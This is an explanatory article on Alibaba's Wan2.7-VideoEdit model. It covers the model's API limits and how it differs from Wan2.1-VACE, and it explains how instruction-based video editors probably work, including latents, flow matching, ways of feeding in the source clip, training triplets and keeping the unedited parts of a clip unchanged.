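# Natural-language video editing in Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video

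## What is Wan2.7-VideoEdit, and what does it accept and return?

Wan2.7-VideoEdit is an AI video-editing model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in April 2026. The user submits a short clip and a written instruction, and the model returns a new clip with the change made. One example in *Wan 2.7*, Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, pairs a clip of a train with the instruction "Remove the train from the video. Keep everything else the same." The user doesn't outline the train or select any frames, so the model has to work out from the instruction what to remove, where it is in every frame and what to put in its place.

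Instruction-based editing is the usual name for changing an existing video by describing the change in words, without marking regions or frames by hand. The video the user submits is the source clip. In the train example, the user asks for a change and also for preservation, which means keeping everything the user did not ask to change, including the rest of the scenery, the light and the camera movement. Preservation is limited here because the train hid part of the landscape, so the model must invent what was behind it.

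Wan2.7-VideoEdit has no setting for how much of the picture to preserve, so users who want to control this have to do so in the instruction. Six of the example instructions in Alibaba's guide contain the sentence "Keep everything else the same", and others name a particular thing to leave unchanged, such as a river or a woman's actions.

The user can add a reference image to show a person, garment or object that is hard to describe in words. In another of Alibaba's examples, a character with a horse's head puts on a striped sweater from a reference image. Alibaba also documents a looser kind of editing, in which the source clip supplies only a movement, a camera path or a special effect, and the reference image supplies the person to apply it to. For example, a user might submit a film of one person dancing and a photograph of another, and ask for the second person to dance in the same way.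 The model then has to preserve the motion, but little of the original picture remains.

### The Wan2.7-Video suite

Wan, or Wanxiang in Chinese, is Alibaba's family of models for making images and video. Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi laboratory launched Wan2.7-Video on 3 April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model*. Although Alibaba often refers to it as a single model, it consists of four, which the company lists in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*, its launch announcement:

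- Wan2.7-t2v makes a video from a written description.
- Wan2.7-i2v makes a video from a picture, and can also continue an existing video.
- Wan2.7-r2v makes new scenes around people or objects from reference material. Alibaba Cloud recommends it for keeping a character consistent from one scene to the next.
- Wan2.7-videoedit, the subject here, changes a video that already exists.

Some of what Alibaba advertised in April applies to the suite but not to the editor. The announcement gives a video length of 2 to 15 seconds, and Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) repeated the figure for the whole suite, but that range applies to newly generated video. The editor accepts source clips of 2 to 10 seconds and returns videos no longer than 10 seconds. Alibaba also said the suite takes text, images, video and audio, while the editor's product page, Alibaba Cloud's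 *wan2.7-videoedit*, lists only text, images and video as inputs. A source clip can have a soundtrack, but the user cannot submit a separate sound file to guide the edit.

### How it differs from Wan2.1-VACE

Before Wan2.7-VideoEdit, Alibaba already had a video editor called Wan2.1-VACE, short for "Video All-in-one Creation and Editing". Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced it in May 2025 as an open-source model that combined several generation and editing functions. Alibaba also hosts a version for paying customers. The two editors have overlapping functions but require very different inputs from the user.

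A user of the hosted Wan2.1-VACE first specifies a function. Alibaba Cloud's *General video editing* (2026) lists five: merging several reference images into a video, repainting a video, editing a local area, extending a video in time and expanding its frame. Each function has its own settings. Repainting, for instance, gives an existing movement a new appearance, and the user must choose which features of the original to keep: facial expressions and body movements, body movements alone, the composition and outlines of motion, or the lines of a sketch. An optional number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly those features constrain the output, and higher values keep it closer to the original.

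To change part of the picture, the older tool, Wan2.1-VACE, uses a mask, which marks the pixels it may change. *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that model, lists removing a subject among the masked edits, so a user would have to mark the train before taking it out. Wan2.7-VideoEdit accepts a video, reference images and text but has no field for a mask, so its users have to describe the change in writing.

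| | Wan2.1-VACE, hosted version | Wan2.7-VideoEdit |
|---|---|---|
| How the user specifies the edit | A named function with its own settings, plus text | A written instruction |
| Marking a region | With a mask, for local edits | Not possible |
| Source clip | Up to 5 seconds and 50 MB (repainting) | 2 to 10 seconds, up to 100 MB |
| Reference images | Up to 3 (multi-image function) | Up to 4 |
| Output | 720P, up to 5 seconds, no sound | 720P or 1080P, up to 10 seconds, with original or new sound |

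Wan2.7-VideoEdit is easier to use than the older Wan2.1-VACE and handles longer clips, but it gives the user less control. A mask lets the user decide where a change has to stop, whereas the newer model has to infer the boundary from a sentence and may infer it wrongly. Alibaba's advice on which model to use is not entirely consistent. Its guide recommends Wan2.7-VideoEdit as simpler and better all round, and the product page describes it as suitable for both local and global edits. But Alibaba Cloud's general advice on choosing a model still recommends Wan2.1-VACE for inpainting (filling in part of a picture), outpainting (extending a picture beyond its edges) and local editing. The most plausible explanation is that the newer model can change one object in a scene when told to in words, while the older one remains the choice for anyone who wants to mark the exact area.

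### A request from start to finish

Alibaba has disclosed little about how the model works internally, but it documents in detail how to use it. Developers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it jobs. The current rules for the API are in Alibaba Cloud's Chinese-language reference, *万相2.7-视频编辑API参考*.

Each job takes exactly one source clip, in MP4 or MOV format, which the customer must first place where Alibaba's servers can fetch it, such as a public web address or Alibaba's temporary storage. The clip's width and height must each be between 240 and 4,096 pixels, and neither may be more than eight times the other. Reference images are optional and can be up to 20 MB each. The customer can include them in the request in encoded form instead of uploading them first.

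The limit on reference images has risen since the launch. On 3 April 2026 it was three in Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference* (2026), but the current Chinese reference and the developers' guide both allow four. Descriptions of the model that give three are out of date.

The instruction can be in Chinese or English and up to 5,000 characters long. A Chinese character and a Latin letter each count as one, so an instruction in Chinese can be far more detailed. Alibaba's system cuts off anything over the limit, so a request to keep parts of the video unchanged might be lost if it comes at the end of a very long instruction. A second text field, of up to 500 characters, is for describing what should not appear in the picture. Alibaba suggests listing common faults of generated images, such as low resolution and extra fingers.

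By default, a large language model rewrites the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Alibaba Cloud says this clearly improves the results of short instructions but makes the job take longer. The documented response to a finished job includes the original instruction but has no field for the rewritten one, so a user whose edit went wrong cannot easily tell whether the rewriting or the video model was at fault. The user can test this by turning rewriting off and running the job again. Alibaba Cloud recommended leaving rewriting off for repainting with the older Wan2.1-VACE, but its sample requests for Wan2.7-VideoEdit all leave it on.

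A handful of further settings determine the form of the output:

- **Resolution.** The choice is between 720P and 1080P, which for a widescreen video means 1,280 by 720 or 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The default is 1080P, which costs more.
- **Shape.** The output follows the proportions of the source clip approximately, unless the customer picks one of five fixed formats, among them widescreen, upright and square.
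- **Length.** The output is as long as the source clip. The customer can ask for less, in which case the system keeps the opening seconds and drops the rest. There is no way to ask for more.
- **Sound.** By default, the system may generate new sound if the instruction describes sound, and otherwise may keep the original. A stricter setting forces it to keep the original soundtrack.

According to Alibaba Cloud's English reference from April, the default setting keeps the original sound unless the instruction describes sound. The current Chinese version says only that the system "may" keep it. The stricter setting is therefore safer for edits that must preserve the soundtrack, such as changing only the background behind someone who is speaking.

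The customer can fix the "seed", the number from which the system draws its randomness, to make a result easier to reproduce, but Alibaba warns that even the same seed does not guarantee the same video. Submitting the train clip twice can therefore produce two different backgrounds where the train used to be. Such randomness is typical of diffusion models, which produce images or video by turning random noise into a picture step by step. Alibaba has not said that Wan2.7-VideoEdit is a diffusion model, but this is a reasonable inference because other Wan models are. Wan-Animate-2, an animation model that Alibaba published in August 2026, runs in a software library for diffusion models, as Wan-AI's *Wan-Animate-2* documents.

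The customer's program sends the completed request and receives a number for the job, which enters a queue. The program then has to keep checking whether the job has finished, and Alibaba recommends doing so about every 15 seconds. The job's status can be waiting, running, successful, failed or cancelled. Alibaba does not charge for failed jobs.

Editing typically takes one to five minutes but can take longer. The Chinese reference contains sample records of two finished jobs, each with a source clip of about five seconds and 720P output. One job waited ten seconds in the queue and then ran for 3 minutes and 44 seconds. The other waited eleven seconds and ran for 10 minutes and 28 seconds, about twice the upper end of the typical range. Two samples from a manual can't establish the average speed, but they suggest that a customer cannot predict the wait from a clip's length and resolution,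 and that a short time in the queue doesn't guarantee a quick result.

A successful job returns a link to one MP4 video. Users have to download the file within 24 hours, after which Alibaba deletes it and the link and job number expire. The response also includes the lengths of the source clip and the output. Alibaba bills for the sum of the two, so a five-second edit counts as about ten seconds. A user who wants several versions to choose from has to submit and pay for a separate job for each.

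For professional work, the limits on length and resolution matter most. A one-minute scene would need at least six jobs, and the API has no setting that links one job to the next. Apart from reusing the same reference images, the user has little way to make an invented background or a new coat look the same in every piece. The model accepts a 4K source clip of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels but returns at most 1,920 by 1,080 in widescreen, so even the parts the user asked to leave alone come back with a quarter of the original pixels.

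### Whether the weights are public

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model independently of its maker. Some blogs describe Wan2.7's weights as openly available. For example, PonPon's *WAN 2.7* describes a model with 27 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free commercial use.

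Alibaba's own pages do not support that description. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud offered Wan2.7-Video through Model Studio, its service for developers, and through the official Wan website, with integration into the Qwen app, but mentioned no download. When the company released Wan2.1-VACE as an open-source model in 2025, it said so in the first sentence of the announcement.

The official repositories support this. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan*, the Wan team's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows four public repositories and names no Wan2.7 model. Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 there were six repositories on GitHub and 27 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, none with a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud has a commercial interest because it sells access to video models, including closed ones, but the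 lists are public and anyone can repeat the count.

Alibaba's newest open release, Wan-Animate-2, came out four months after Wan2.7-Video, but Wan-AI, Alibaba's official Hugging Face account, published it as Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B. Alibaba evidently still publishes specialised models based on the older generation while keeping its leading video models to itself.

The blogs' figures probably come from that older generation, since both details in their description match Wan2.2. The official repository for the Wan2.2 text-to-video model is Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*. Atlas Cloud lists the model with 27 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active at each step, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has published no weights for Wan2.7-VideoEdit, so customers cannot run the model on their own machines or retrain it for a particular purpose, and researchers can study it only by submitting clips and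 examining the results.

### Availability since Wan3.0

Wan3.0 has succeeded Wan2.7 as Alibaba's newest generation of video models. The company opened a public beta in early August 2026 and, as TechNode reported, officially launched the model later that month. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026) dates the launch to 24 August. Wan3.0 generates clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the maximum of the Wan2.7 suite, and its inputs can include existing videos and office documents.

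Alibaba still offers the older editor, Wan2.7-VideoEdit. In the current API reference for the model, Alibaba advises customers to move to new server addresses for Beijing and Singapore. The product page also lists Tokyo, with a limit of 300 requests a minute per customer in each of the three regions.

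## How can a model change one thing in a video and keep the rest?

Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement describes how Wan2.7-VideoEdit works in a single sentence, which mentions training on "aligned video edits" and a "novel end-to-end architecture". "Aligned video edits" most likely means pairs of clips, one from before an edit and one from after, that match frame by frame. "End-to-end" usually means that one trained system does the whole job instead of a chain of separate tools. The sentence omits the model's size, the amount and origin of its training data, and how the source clip enters the network.

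Other research groups have published far more about their own editors than Alibaba has about Wan2.7-VideoEdit, and several of them started from Alibaba's open Wan models. Their papers and Alibaba's report on Wan2.1 suggest that an editor of this kind compresses the source clip, starts from random noise, and turns the noise step by step into a new compressed clip, using the instruction and the source as guides. It then converts the result back into pixels. All of this is inference for Wan2.7-VideoEdit, though some parts are much safer to infer than others.

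### Compression into latents

A five-second clip at 720P contains more than 200 million colour values, too many for a large network to process directly. *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) explains that modern video generators instead work on compressed numerical forms of video, called latents. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns pixels into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. Wan2.7-VideoEdit almost certainly works this way too.

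Alibaba has not published compression figures for Wan2.7, but it did for Wan2.1, an earlier model from 2025. Wan2.1's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, according to Alibaba Cloud's technical report. It compresses the first frame only in space, so the same network can also handle still images. Each position in the latent holds 16 numbers, called channels, compared with three for each pixel.

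For a clip of 81 frames at 1,280 by 720 pixels, the arithmetic is as follows:

- **Time.** The first frame keeps a slot of its own and the other 80 shrink to 20, which makes 21 latent frames.
- **Space.** Each latent frame is 160 positions wide and 90 high.
- **Total.** The latent holds 21 × 90 × 160 × 16, or about 4.8 million numbers. The original had about 224 million colour values, roughly 46 times as many.

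The main network, a diffusion transformer, then groups the latent's positions into two-by-two blocks. Each block becomes one token, the unit a transformer processes. This halves the width and height again, so the clip becomes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), a paper on a different video editor, gives the same formula for a VAE with the same compression factors, so the formula isn't specific to Wan2.1.

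*Mamoda2.5* (2026), from ByteDance, describes an editor that uses a VAE from Alibaba's Wan2.2. This VAE shrinks height and width by 16 instead of 8, which leaves about a quarter as many tokens. Alibaba has used both compression factors, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many tokens Wan2.7-VideoEdit handles.

### Flow matching

Wan2.1 learned to generate video by a method called flow matching. Training starts with the latent of a real video, written $x_1$, and a block of random noise of the same shape, written $x_0$. The training program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

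$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture $x_t$ is pure noise and at $t = 1$ it is the finished video. In between, it lies on a straight line from one to the other. The velocity, meaning the direction and rate of change along that line, is the same at every point:

$$v_t = x_1 - x_0$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the text, and has to predict the velocity without access to $x_1$. The training loss measures how far off it is:

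$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, c, t; \theta) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the network's prediction, $c$ is the text in numerical form, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over the whole latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over videos, noise samples and values of $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average smaller.

Suppose, for example, that at one position the noise is −1 and the video's value is 3. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. If the network correctly predicts 4, following that velocity for the remaining three-quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 4 = 3, which takes the mixture from 0 to the video's value.

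To make a new video, the system starts from fresh noise at $t = 0$, has the network predict a velocity, moves the latent a short way in that direction and repeats. It needs many short steps because the first predictions are vague. Many different videos are compatible with the same noise, and a network trained to minimise squared error predicts something like their average. As the picture emerges, fewer videos remain possible. In *Mamoda2.5*'s speed comparison, a large Wan2.2 model takes 40 steps. *Mamoda2.5* also reports that the early steps mainly fix the overall structure and the later ones the details.

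Editing needs only a small change to this procedure. The target $x_1$ becomes the latent of the edited clip, and the condition $c$ includes the source clip as well as the instruction. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an editor with this objective on top of a Wan2.2 model in *Kiwi-Edit*. The loss has no separate term for preservation. In good training examples, however, most of the edited clip is identical to the source, so a network that copies those parts makes smaller errors than one that changes them. The network therefore learns to copy them, which makes preservation likely but not guaranteed.

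Alibaba has not confirmed that Wan2.7-VideoEdit uses flow matching, but it probably does, since Wan2.1 used it and outside developers still use it with Wan2.2.

### Feeding in the instruction and the source clip

The network needs the text, the source clip and any reference images in a form it can use. Wan2.1 handles text through cross-attention. Attention lets each token in a transformer draw information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In cross-attention, the video tokens draw on a separate set of text tokens, 512 in Wan2.1.

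Cross-attention conveys meaning well but exact position poorly. Lin and colleagues judged it insufficient for preserving fine spatial detail, so they fed the source clip to the network more directly. Developers can do this in several ways.

**Joining channels.** The developer stacks the source clip's latent on the noisy latent, so each position holds both the noise and the original content for that place and time. With Wan2.1's latents, that would mean 32 numbers per position instead of 16. Liang, Guan and colleagues used this method with a Wan2.2 model in *CoT-Edit* and had to widen only the layer that reads the latent. The number of tokens stays the same, so the method adds almost no computation. It suits edits such as removing a train while keeping the landscape in place. It is less suitable when the camera or a person has to move differently, because the matching content then belongs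 at another position.

**Adding features.** Lin and colleagues use a separate layer to convert the source latent into tokens, then add these to the noisy tokens, number by number. A factor that depends on $t$ sets how strongly the source is weighted at each stage. This version scored 2.63 out of 5 for removing objects, compared with 2.08 for the version that joins channels. When the noise and the source shared the same input layer, the score fell to 1.01. Removing the time-dependent factor lowered the score only from 2.63 to 2.58, which barely supports Lin and colleagues' description of it as critical.

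**Joining sequences.** The developer can also turn the source clip into tokens and append them to the noisy ones. Every output token can then draw on any position or moment in the source. ByteDance's editor does this, and also puts the instruction and reference images in the same sequence. The method is flexible enough for new movements and camera paths, but it takes the most compute.

VACE, the research model behind Alibaba's older editor, leaves the original video generator unchanged and adds a second, smaller network to process the inputs. VACE first uses the mask to split the source into two videos, one with the pixels to change and one with the pixels to keep. The VAE compresses both, and the system combines them with the mask to form context tokens. The second network, built from copies of some of the generator's layers, processes these tokens and adds its outputs to the generator at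 several depths. Training changes only the second network, so the generator cannot lose its existing abilities.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the side network with joining channels and retraining everything. The two methods gave similar results, but the side network learned faster. They used a small generator, LTX-Video, and compared training loss, which is a weaker test than comparing finished videos. Together with the Kiwi-Edit result, this comparison suggests that no method is best in general and that much depends on the generator and how developers train it.

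Reference images need a different treatment, because a photograph of a sweater does not line up with any frame of the clip. Both VACE and Kiwi-Edit add the image to the sequence so that the network can copy texture from it. At Wan2.1's compression, one 720P image would be 45 × 80 = 3,600 tokens. Four images, the most that Wan2.7-VideoEdit accepts, would add 14,400 tokens, about a fifth as many as the 81-frame clip.

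### What the source clip costs

The way the source clip enters the network also affects how much computation an edit takes. In Wan2.1, generating the 81-frame clip from text alone involves 75,600 tokens, and appending a source clip of the same size would double that to 151,200. Every token in Wan2.1 attends to every other, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the token count, and doubling the tokens roughly quadruples it.

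Doubling the tokens raises total computation less than fourfold, because the rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. If attention accounts for a share $f$ of the original computation, doubling the tokens multiplies the total by $2 + 2f$. If that share is one half, the total triples. Alibaba Cloud reported that attention can take up to 95 per cent of training time for a sequence of a million tokens. At that share, doubling the tokens would nearly quadruple the total.

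Short clips take less computation. *AlbedoEdit* (2026) describes an editor that appends the source clip and two extra images to the input of Wan2.1's 14-billion-parameter model. It worked on clips of 33 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, or only 14,040 tokens before the additions and 31,200 after. Its developers found that the additions roughly doubled memory use and computation, which is consistent with the formula because attention makes up a smaller share of the computation at that length.

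| Method | Example | Tokens for the 81-frame clip at Wan2.1's compression | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining channels | Liang and colleagues | 75,600 | Little extra computation; source and output must line up |
| Adding features | Lin and colleagues | 75,600 | Little extra computation; source and output must line up |
| Joining sequences | *Mamoda2.5* | 151,200 | About four times the attention cost |
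| Side network | Jiang and colleagues | 75,600, plus as many in the side network | Extra layers to store and run |

Wan2.7-VideoEdit returns at most ten seconds of video at 1080P. With the same compression and Wan2.1's 16 frames a second, a clip of that size would be about 335,000 tokens. Appending a source clip would bring the total to about 670,000, almost nine times as many as in the 720P example without a source, and attention would take nearly 80 times as much computation. This is a plausible reason for the ten-second limit, although Alibaba has not given one.

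Developers have reduced the computation that editing requires. ByteDance's model uses stronger compression and activates only 3 billion of its 25 billion parameters at a time. The company also trained a version that needs 4 steps instead of 30, which cut the main calculation for an 81-frame edit at 480P from 69 seconds to 9.2.

The method Wan2.7-VideoEdit uses is unknown. Its ability to transfer only a movement or a camera path would suit joined sequences best, but this is weak evidence because VACE can also transfer movement if it receives a suitable guide, such as a moving stick figure. Alibaba charges for the source clip as well as the output, but that doesn't identify the method either, since every method has to process both.

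### Training triplets

To learn editing, a network needs examples called triplets, each made up of a source clip, an instruction and the edited result. Triplets are plentiful for image editing but not for video editing. According to ByteDance's developers, the result in a good triplet must follow the instruction, look natural where it was changed, and stay consistent with the source everywhere else.

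Ordinary filming almost never produces such pairs. In the train example, a crew would have to film the same landscape with and without the train, with the same camera movement, clouds and light. Pairs for edits to what people do are even harder to film, because an actor who repeats a scene with one gesture changed will also change many other things.

A few sources of real video pairs exist. *HorizonComposer* (2026) uses Boreas, a collection of recordings from a car that drove the same routes in different seasons. It matches each frame of one drive to the nearest frame from a drive on another day, and accounts for stops in traffic, which would otherwise pair a moving clip with an almost frozen one. A model that can interpret images then describes the weather and light in both clips and turns the difference into an instruction. This yields real examples of snow replacing sunshine, but none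 of a train being removed. Game engines offer exact control instead, and *MoRoute* (2026) uses Unreal Engine 5 to render pairs for replacing characters and transferring camera movement.

Most triplets, however, come from other AI models. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *InsViE-1M*, built a set of about one million, starting from real footage in 1080p. Their procedure for a video has four steps:

1. An image editor changes only the first frame, several times over, with different strengths.
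2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compares the versions and picks the best one.
3. A video model carries the change through the remaining frames.
4. GPT-4o scores the finished clip, and a separate program checks whether its motion still matches the original.

Filtering the data without the motion check raised the error in the trained editor's motion from 4.84 to 6.58. About 450,000 of the triplets are less lifelike because they started as edited photographs, which the researchers turned into short clips by moving a crop across the picture. These clips have camera movement, but nothing in the scene moves. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o's visual judgement limits the quality of the filtering, and that their 25-frame clips may be too short to prepare a model for longer videos.

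Later datasets are larger and combine more tools. *FlowMimic* (2026) describes how the makers of Señorita-2M used a different specialised model for each type of edit, such as changing the style or removing an object, while the makers of OpenVE-3M combined language models with a Wan2.1 video generator. ByteDance's developers point out that an error at any stage of such a chain passes to the next and limits the quality of the final pair.

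ByteDance's own method, from May 2026, generates both videos in the pair. A language model writes two descriptions that differ only in the edit, such as a landscape with and without a train, and a video generator makes a clip from each. If the clips were generated independently, the landscapes would differ, and they usually still do when both clips start from the same noise. The developers let both clips share the first denoising steps, which determine the composition, and then generate the rest separately. They also use each pair in reverse, so an example of removing a train also serves as an example of adding one.

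To test their data, the ByteDance researchers trained the same model on an existing public dataset and on their own. With their data, the overall score out of 10 rose from 7.57 to 8.83 for adding objects and from 8.16 to 8.79 for removing them. But Wu and colleagues had earlier criticised a dataset with synthetic source clips, arguing that editing models trained on it handle real footage less well. The ByteDance comparison does not separate that risk from the benefit of better matched pairs.

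Reference images add a fourth element to each example. Lin and colleagues made them by locating the new object in the edited clip, cutting it out and having an image editor place it on a clean background. Strict filtering kept 477,000 of 3.7 million candidate samples, about one in eight. The drawback is that these reference images match the edited clip unusually well, whereas a customer's photograph of a sweater will have different light and folds. MoRoute criticises references from the same frame for encouraging a copy-and-paste look, and takes its own from other moments of a longer video.

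The newest approach avoids making video pairs. *Improving and Expanding Video Editing Capabilities Without Videos* (Xie, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats a photograph as a video with one frame. The video editor starts from noise and tries to edit the photograph. At every step, an image editor predicts a velocity from the same noisy latent, and training moves the video editor's prediction towards that one. After only 200 training updates, the video editors applied what they had learned to whole clips. One editor's average score on changes to actions, expressions and body movements rose from 1.17 to 3.33 out of 5.

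This works because both editors use the same latent space, so the same numbers stand for the same picture in each. Xie and colleagues list Wan2.1, the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 and Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image among the models that share a latent space. Alibaba could therefore have used image editing to improve its video editor, but it is not known whether it did so for Wan2.7, or whether its "aligned video edits" are filmed, rendered or generated. Because real pairs are rare, a large share of these edits is most likely synthetic.

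### Interpreting the instruction

A short instruction often leaves out information that an editing system needs. For example, "Change the yellow dog into an orange cat" is harder to follow when the clip contains several dogs. A text encoder like Wan2.1's converts the words into numbers without access to the clip, so the video network has to find the right dog by itself. Newer editing systems use a multimodal language model, which processes pictures as well as text, for part of this work.

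In Kiwi-Edit, a small 3-billion-parameter model of this type receives frames of the source clip, the instruction and any reference image together. The developers add 512 learnable "query" tokens to its input for a video edit, or 768 when there is a reference image. After the model has processed everything, these tokens hold a numerical summary of the intended edit, which is used instead of a written answer. A connecting layer converts the summary into a form that the video network can use through cross-attention. The network uses the summary to determine what to change and takes the exact layout from the source latent.

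To get the two networks to work together, Lin and colleagues first train almost only the parts that connect them, using edited images, and then train the video network. When they skipped the first stage, the score for removing objects dropped from 2.84 to 1.47. Passing on the visual features of reference images as well as the summary made less difference, raising the score for matching a reference object only from 3.20 to 3.30.

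CoT-Edit interprets the instruction in an explicit planning step. It is named after "chain of thought", the practice of having a language model reason in written steps before it answers. A planning model first identifies the type of edit and the object to edit. It then tracks the object across selected frames, separates the object's movement from the camera's, and checks the plan against physical constraints such as gravity and contact. It outputs a more detailed instruction and a series of boxes that show where the edit belongs in each frame. A second component turns the boxes into precise masks, and a third carries out the edit.

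A later version of the paper, *CoT-Edit* (2026), tests the reasoning on a request for a ping-pong ball. The ball moved implausibly without the written steps, but with them it followed an arc, hit the table and bounced. This happened whether the planner was an open model from Alibaba or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single example can't measure how well the method works, but it illustrates how a plan can supply details missing from the instruction. The design also makes mistakes more consequential, because if the planner draws a box around the wrong dog, every later step targets the wrong place.

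A more capable language model does not always make an image generator better at following instructions. In controlled tests of image generation, ByteDance's developers replaced the type of text encoder used in Wan2.1 with a larger multimodal model. When the network received the encoder's output through cross-attention, the score for following instructions fell from 67.30 to 65.52. When the output joined the main token sequence instead, the score rose from 67.93 to 68.50. The developers conclude that how the encoder connects to the network matters more than the choice of encoder.

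The only documented step of this kind in Wan2.7-VideoEdit is that a language model can optionally rewrite the instruction, much like the fuller instruction in CoT-Edit. Wu and colleagues found that their editor did slightly worse when an instruction contained irrelevant words, because few of its training examples did. Rewriting can help by bringing a customer's wording closer to the video model's training examples. Alibaba has not disclosed whether its system also plans boxes or masks internally.

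### Why preservation is hard

A diffusion editor generates the entire clip, including the parts that should look the same as before, whereas a person removing an object in conventional editing software changes only some of the pixels. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that an edit can look plausible and still be wrong because it damaged the surrounding content.

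Some of the loss occurs before the network edits anything, because the VAE discards information. Even a perfect copy of the source latent would not decode into exactly the original pixels. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) documents this for image models that fill in a marked region, where pixels outside the region also change and the errors are larger for small and rare objects. In a video, that makes distant faces and the lettering on signs vulnerable. *PromptPack* (2026) points out that the damage also builds up when a user edits the result of an earlier edit. For example, removing a train with one request and changing the weather with the next compresses the footage twice.

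The training loss is a second difficulty because it averages errors over the whole latent, so a small mistake in a face at the edge of the frame barely affects it. The synthetic triplets can also be flawed. If the background shifts slightly between the source and the supposedly correct result, the network learns to allow such shifts. ByteDance's developers tried to counter this with a final round of training that rewarded the model for keeping unedited regions similar to the source, among other qualities.

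Preserving the source clip more strongly can interfere with the requested edit, because the clip still contains the train that the user wants removed. The editor from Wu and colleagues has separate strength settings for the source clip and the instruction. At each step, the network makes one prediction with neither of them, one with the source alone and one with both, and the settings determine how much the differences between these predictions count. *Edit-VAR* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an editor that does not use diffusion: holding the edited region closer to the source can leave the requested change incomplete. Results improved when the background and the part to be edited had different strengths. Wan2.7-VideoEdit offers customers no such control, so Alibaba must have fixed the balance itself or left it to the network.

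The most reliable remedy is to put the original pixels back afterwards. PromptPack does this for images with a simple formula:

$$X_{\text{out}} = U \odot \widehat{X} + (1 - U) \odot X_{\text{src}}$$

$\widehat{X}$ is the edited picture, $X_{\text{src}}$ is the original, and $U$ is a mask with the value 1 where the edit belongs and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the output is exactly the original. Softening the mask's edge hides the seam but leaves a narrow band in which the two pictures mix. CoT-Edit finishes its videos in a similar way. For changing text in videos, *ViTeX-Bench* (2026) first compares the colours around the edited area in both versions and corrects those in the new one so that the patch does not stand out.

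Alibaba has not documented any such step for Wan2.7-VideoEdit. Customers can do it themselves in ordinary editing software by laying the changed part of the output over the original clip, provided the two still line up. This would also keep the full resolution of a 4K source outside that part. But the mask has to cover everything the edit affects, which for a train includes its shadow and any reflection in a river. For a new style, different weather or another camera path, there is nothing to paste back because every pixel should change. Then the identity of the people and the layout of the scene depend entirely on what the network carries over from the source.

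## Which changes can it make, and what does each require?

Kinds of edit differ most in how much of the source clip the model can reuse. When a user adds a piece of chocolate to a cup, almost every pixel can stay the same. Making the camera circle a person changes every pixel, and much of the new picture shows things the original camera never filmed. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide covers both kinds of edit and many in between, with example instructions for each. The company doesn't rank them by difficulty, but the amount the model has to generate gives a rough order, from objects and clothing at the easy end to new dialogue, new camera paths and copied movements at the hard end.

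### Objects and clothing

One of the simplest instructions in the guide is "Add a black square piece of chocolate to the cup". The model has to change only a small part of the picture and keep the rest the same, but the chocolate must sit behind the rim, match the scene's lighting and move with the cup if somebody lifts it.

"Change the cat to a dog" requires more, because the two animals have different outlines. Where the dog is narrower than the cat, the model has to fill in background that the cat was hiding. The dog also has to make the cat's movements with legs of a different length. In another example, a cartoon-like cat replaces a girl who is singing, so the cat's mouth has to match her singing.

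Any plausible dog will do unless the user supplies a reference image, which viewers can compare with the result. When the horse-headed character puts on the striped sweater, the stripes have to match the photograph, bend with the character's body and stay consistent from frame to frame. If the photograph shows only the front of the sweater and the character turns around, the model must invent the back.

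Users can combine words and pictures in one instruction. A sample in Alibaba Cloud's API reference describes a flashy outfit in words and takes a hat from a reference image. The guide explains how to attach four images but has no example instruction that distinguishes between several of them, so naming what each one shows is safest. The API does not support transparent backgrounds in PNG files, so even a cut-out garment has some background that the model must ignore.

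### Season, weather, light and background

Edits to the surroundings change most of the picture but leave the people and their movements alone. The guide's example for a change of season is "Change the background season to a snowy winter, with snow covering the trees", with an added instruction to keep the river the same. The snow has to stay on the same branches in every frame, even as the camera moves. If the water reflects the trees, an exact copy of the old river would show green trees beneath white ones, so the model has to keep the water's shape and flow while changing its reflections.

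Another example, changing a cloudy day to a sunny one, raises a similar problem because the model has to add shadows that point in a consistent direction and move with the people who cast them. Alibaba's lighting example is an instruction to replace white light with a warm tone while maintaining the details of the character's skin. This requires the model to treat the person and the surroundings differently, whereas a simple colour filter would tint both.

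Replacing the background is the most demanding edit in this group. Alibaba's example moves a woman to a gym without changing what she does. The model has to separate her from the old setting, down to the strands of her hair, put a floor under her feet and make the gym shift correctly as the camera moves. It also has to generate the gym's contents, including any equipment, signs and other people.

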